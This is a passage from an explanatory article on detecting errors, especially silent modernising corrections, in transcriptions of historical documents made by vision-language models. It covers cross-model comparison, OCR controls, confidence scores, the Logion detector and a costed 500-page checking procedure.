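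The three models' errors in Humphries' test were far from independent. Gemini 3 Pro got about 1.4 per cent of the words wrong. If the other two had similar error rates and all three erred independently, they should have shared about 0.03 errors in the whole test, but they shared 33. Similar training could explain this, and so could damage, which makes a word hard for every model to read, although damage can't explain "Moose".

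Models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many models on standard tests. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so comparing models may become less useful as they improve.

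*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. Models will make the same mistake more often on these legal questions, which have only a few wrong answers, than in transcription, where a word can be transcribed wrongly in dozens of ways. Silent corrections are an exception, because there is usually only one expected word for the models to substitute.

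An editor should therefore choose models from different developers and still treat unanimous agreement with some caution. That choice isn't always available. A reader who commented on Humphries' post found that no other model could match Gemini on Polish handwriting, which left only two Gemini models to compare.

### OCR without a language model, and the harder reading

A program without a language model makes different errors from a VLM, so it can reveal changes that all the VLMs make. The editor runs both on the same pages, matches their outputs word by word, discards differences in hyphenation and layout, and checks the differences that remain.

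On clean print, comparing the output of two tools leaves few places to check. In the DAISY Consortium's test, Gemini's first conversion had four errors and FineReader, with its language set to English, had seven. None of the errors coincided, so a comparison would have flagged 11 places in about 70,000 words, which a person could have resolved in a few minutes.

The harder-reading rule, which favours the less expected of two readings, can't reliably settle disagreements between a VLM and traditional OCR. It helps catch silent corrections because a VLM is much more likely to change "theme" to "them" than the reverse. But traditional OCR misreads letters, and a misread letter usually produces an unexpected word too, so the rule can favour the OCR error.

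| Expected form | Unexpected form | On the page |
|---|---|---|
| them | theme | theme |
| dentist | denturist | denturist |
| Cobequid | Cobeguid | Cobequid |
| français | franpais | français |

The harder reading is wrong in the last two rows, which are misreadings by PaddleOCR-VL and FineReader. Making an exception for nonsense, as textual critics do, wouldn't solve the problem, because "Franpais" could have been a misprint, and only the image shows that it wasn't.

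For machine copies, the rule is better used to decide what to check. Where two transcriptions differ and one has the expected word, a person checks the image. If there are too many such places, a program can sort them by how much more probable the expected word is than the other word in that context, because a VLM would be most likely to change the text where the difference is largest.

This sorting is essential on difficult material. docTR had a median word error rate of 25 per cent on the Uruguayan microfilm, which would put roughly 80 places on the list for a typical page. A recogniser trained on similar documents helps a great deal. On Karamolegkou and colleagues' Arabic pages, Tesseract had a median word error rate of 78 per cent, while a version of the program Kraken trained on similar books had 18 per cent. Gardella and colleagues suspect that traditional OCR and VLMs fail in different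 places and suggest combining them, though they say the idea needs more testing.

The method misses a correction if the traditional program misreads the text as the same word, as it might by reading "rnodern" as "modern". A recogniser trained on modernised or expanded transcriptions is also a poor control, since it will have learned some of the same changes.

### Names, numbers and old forms

An overall error rate can hide mistakes in the words that users search for, so Gardella and colleagues recommend marking names, dates, identifiers and other key facts in the reference text and scoring them separately. Mariño and colleagues have since done this for the Uruguayan pages. For old spelling, Levchenko measures the period letters that a model keeps (HCPR) and the obsolete letters that it adds (AIR).

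To apply this to a new collection, someone transcribes a set of sample pages by hand and marks the names, numbers and old forms. A program then reports the share of each that the model reproduced exactly. It should also count the names in the output that have no counterpart on the page, which Mariño and colleagues' measure does not include.

The reference text also needs checking, for missing text as well as modernised spelling. Semnani and colleagues examined 50 pages by hand and found two whose reference transcription left out part of the page.

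When there is no reference transcription, a person can check every name and number in the model's transcription against the image. This would have caught two of Gemini's four changes to the Canadian report, which were in names. Semnani and colleagues also found that minor errors often occur in proper names.

A list of names and numbers won't include every word that matters. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), by an editor of the letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, reports that Gemini 3 Pro read "Vetos" as "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills. The words contain the same letters, and "Votes" fits well in a sentence about Congress, but neither is a name or number.

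### The model's own confidence

Models can supply two kinds of confidence score. One is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. The other is the probability it assigned to each token as it wrote, which software can read directly if the developer makes it available.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two in the small models Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models had to name the dish in a photograph from four options, and Ferdous degraded the photographs with effects such as blur, glare and compression. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

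Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was nearly constant, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and its AUROC was usually around 0.5. SmolVLM rarely stated a number. The AUROC of the token probabilities was mostly above 0.9 for Qwen2-VL and ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 for SmolVLM.

Some of these results rest on very few errors. Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 clean photographs right, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on a single mistake. The result under strong glare, 0.91 with 13 mistakes, is better evidence. In very dark photographs, accuracy fell to 22 per cent but the token probabilities stayed high, and their AUROC dropped to 0.62, which Ferdous couldn't distinguish from chance. Naming dishes is also a very different task from copying text.

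Token probabilities are already in use for historical documents. *HistoRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions about scanned local history, computes two scores for each line of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

line confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

minimum confidence = the smallest of p₁ to pₙ

If a line has nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.5, the line confidence is 0.92 and the minimum token probability is 0.5. The minimum is more useful for finding silent corrections because these often affect a single word.

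Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, used the whole spread of probabilities at each position. Its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the tokens that the model could have written. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 1 bit if it is torn equally between two tokens. Kaltchenko averaged the entropy over short stretches of GPT-4o's output, typically ten tokens, and compared the highest-scoring stretches with the actual errors on a few scanned pages of mathematics. The vast majority of the errors fell in those stretches. This was a small demonstration on a model that is now old, and the errors were mainly things like missing symbols and mismatched brackets.

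Silent corrections are probably harder to find in this way, because a model's probabilities already include its expectations. In the earlier "theme" example, the model gave "them" a probability of 91 per cent, and the entropy was 0.44 bits. If the context had favoured "them" ten times more strongly, the probability would have been 99 per cent and the entropy only 0.08 bits. A stronger prior therefore makes the model look more confident in its correction. Averaging over ten tokens weakens the signal further.

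*HalLoc* (2025), which proposes a separate detector for invented content in image descriptions, says that token probabilities often correlate poorly with error rates. A poorly calibrated score can still rank the most doubtful words first, which is enough to produce a list of words to check. But Gardella and colleagues consider it an open question whether invented or altered words in transcriptions have lower confidence, and none of these studies measures this.

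A more direct test would be to hide the image and see whether the word remains just as probable. When Karamolegkou and colleagues did this in Arabic, the image tended to contribute less to fluent wrong words than to confusions of similar letters in all three models they analysed. In Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse pattern. An editor using a fixed threshold for the image's contribution would catch one model's inventions and miss another's. The method also requires the model's internal probabilities with the image removed, which most commercial services don't offer.

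### Looking for errors in the text alone

Classicists have built programs that search for copying errors without any image, since the original they want to recover is lost. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, trained a language model on about 70 million words of premodern Greek. The program hides each word in turn and asks the model how probable that word is in its context, and how probable the best alternative is. It considers only alternatives that differ by a letter or so, and computes

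ratio = P(word in the text) / P(most probable similar word)

A very low ratio means that a small change would make the text much more likely, so the word is suspect. Dividing by the best alternative keeps the program from flagging every rare word.

To test this method, the researchers changed one letter in each of 615 paragraphs by the eleventh-century Byzantine writer Michael Psellos, always producing another word that Psellos used. The altered word had the lowest ratio in its paragraph 556 times, about 90 per cent. Ranking words by their probability alone identified only 60 per cent of the altered words.

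The program also found errors that nobody had noticed. One printed edition of Psellos has the puzzling words *ē de* before the saying "sun after clouds". The program flagged them and listed *hēdy* ("sweet") among its suggestions, which gives "sun after clouds is sweet". The manuscript has *hēdy*, which the modern editor had misread.

Real errors were much harder to detect than artificial ones. Brooks, Haubold and colleagues (2024), in *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek*, gave a specialist the 1,000 most suspicious words from part of Psellos' works. After more than 100 hours, the specialist reached a firm decision on 763 and identified 217 errors. Of these, 42 arose when someone digitised a printed edition, 114 when an editor prepared the edition and 61 when a scribe copied a manuscript. The researchers then tested several detectors, again using AUROC.

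| Detector | Digitisation errors | Printing errors | Scribal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Best BERT model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Every detector did worst on scribal errors, or no better than on the other two kinds. This may be partly because some of the scribal labels are wrong, since the specialist had to infer those errors but could check the others against a printed page or a manuscript. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But the researchers' more fundamental explanation is that errors survive for centuries because they make sense.

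*Logion* describes the same problem. If scribes replace difficult readings with easier ones, the altered text may be more probable than the original. On the Canadian report, such a program would flag "theme", the word on the page, and accept the silent correction "them". It looks for mistakes that a language model would correct, so it can't be expected to find places where a model has already corrected the text.

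The dataset probably understates the difficulty, because the researchers used a similar ratio to choose the 1,000 words. Errors that made the text more probable were unlikely to be selected.

ELECTRA may have done best because of its training, in which one network replaces some words with plausible alternatives and another learns to spot the replacements. It is therefore partly trained to recognise words that fit too well. Brooks and colleagues note that it sometimes favours the harder reading, while detectors that rely on probability favour the easier one. A detector trained on real pairs of pages and silently corrected transcriptions might do better still, but for a scanned document, checking the page is simpler.

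### A procedure for a 500-page archive

Suppose an archive has 500 pages of English letters from around 1800, with about 200 words a page, and wants a searchable transcription that keeps the original spelling. Humphries' material was similar, so his rates give a rough idea of the work. The times below are assumptions.

1. Two people each transcribe the same 30 randomly chosen pages from the images, without seeing any machine output, and settle their differences. Nobody who does the later checks sees this reference text.
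2. Three models transcribe all 500 pages, with a prompt that forbids corrections. At least one comes from a different developer. A program compares the number of words that each model produced for each page, which exposes loops and large omissions.
3. A person checks every place where either of the other models differs from the main one. At Humphries' rate, there will be about 3,700.
4. A person checks the names, dates and numbers on which all three models agree. At four a page, that is 2,000.
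5. A recogniser without a language model, trained on the same kind of handwriting, reads the pages again. A program lists the places where all three VLMs have a standard spelling and the recogniser has a different one, and puts likely period spellings such as "Mooss" first. A person checks the first 1,000.
6. A program compares the corrected transcription of the 30 pages with the reference text and counts the errors that remain.

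| Human work | Amount | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the reference pages | 60 page transcriptions | 20 minutes | 20 |
| Disagreements between models | 3,700 places | 10 seconds | 10 |
| Names, dates and numbers | 2,000 places | 10 seconds | 6 |
| Differences from the recogniser | 1,000 places | 10 seconds | 3 |
| Total | 60 page transcriptions and 6,700 places | | 39 |

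The fifth step is the least certain. American University reports that recognisers on the Transkribus platform get fewer than 10 per cent of words wrong after training on a particular collection. An error rate near 10 per cent would produce almost 10,000 differences in this archive, most of them misreadings by the recogniser. Nobody has measured how well the program sorts these differences, so the number of shared modernisations that would be among the first 1,000 is unknown.

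The 30 reference pages, which contain about 6,000 words, show whether the procedure worked. If Humphries' final error rate of 0.33 per cent held and the fourth and fifth steps found nothing more, about 20 errors would remain in them. That would imply between 200 and 515 errors in the whole archive, or a wider range if the errors cluster on a few pages. The reference pages also replace planted errors, which are hard to produce in handwriting. If they contain 300 unusual spellings and the corrected transcription keeps all of them, the rate of silent correction for such spellings is probably below 1 per cent.

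Documentary editors do far more checking. On the Taylor and Fillmore letters, one person transcribes and proofreads each manuscript, and two more rounds of proofreading follow. At least two people examine each manuscript at least four times in total. At 20 minutes a page for transcription and ten for each round of proofreading, 500 pages would take about 417 hours. American University would let a model produce the first draft but keep all three rounds of proofreading, which would still take 250 hours.

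The 39-hour procedure is no substitute for that if the archive wants a diplomatic edition. At Humphries' strict error rate, about 3,500 of the 100,000 words would still differ from the manuscripts, mostly in capitals and punctuation, after someone had checked the disagreements.
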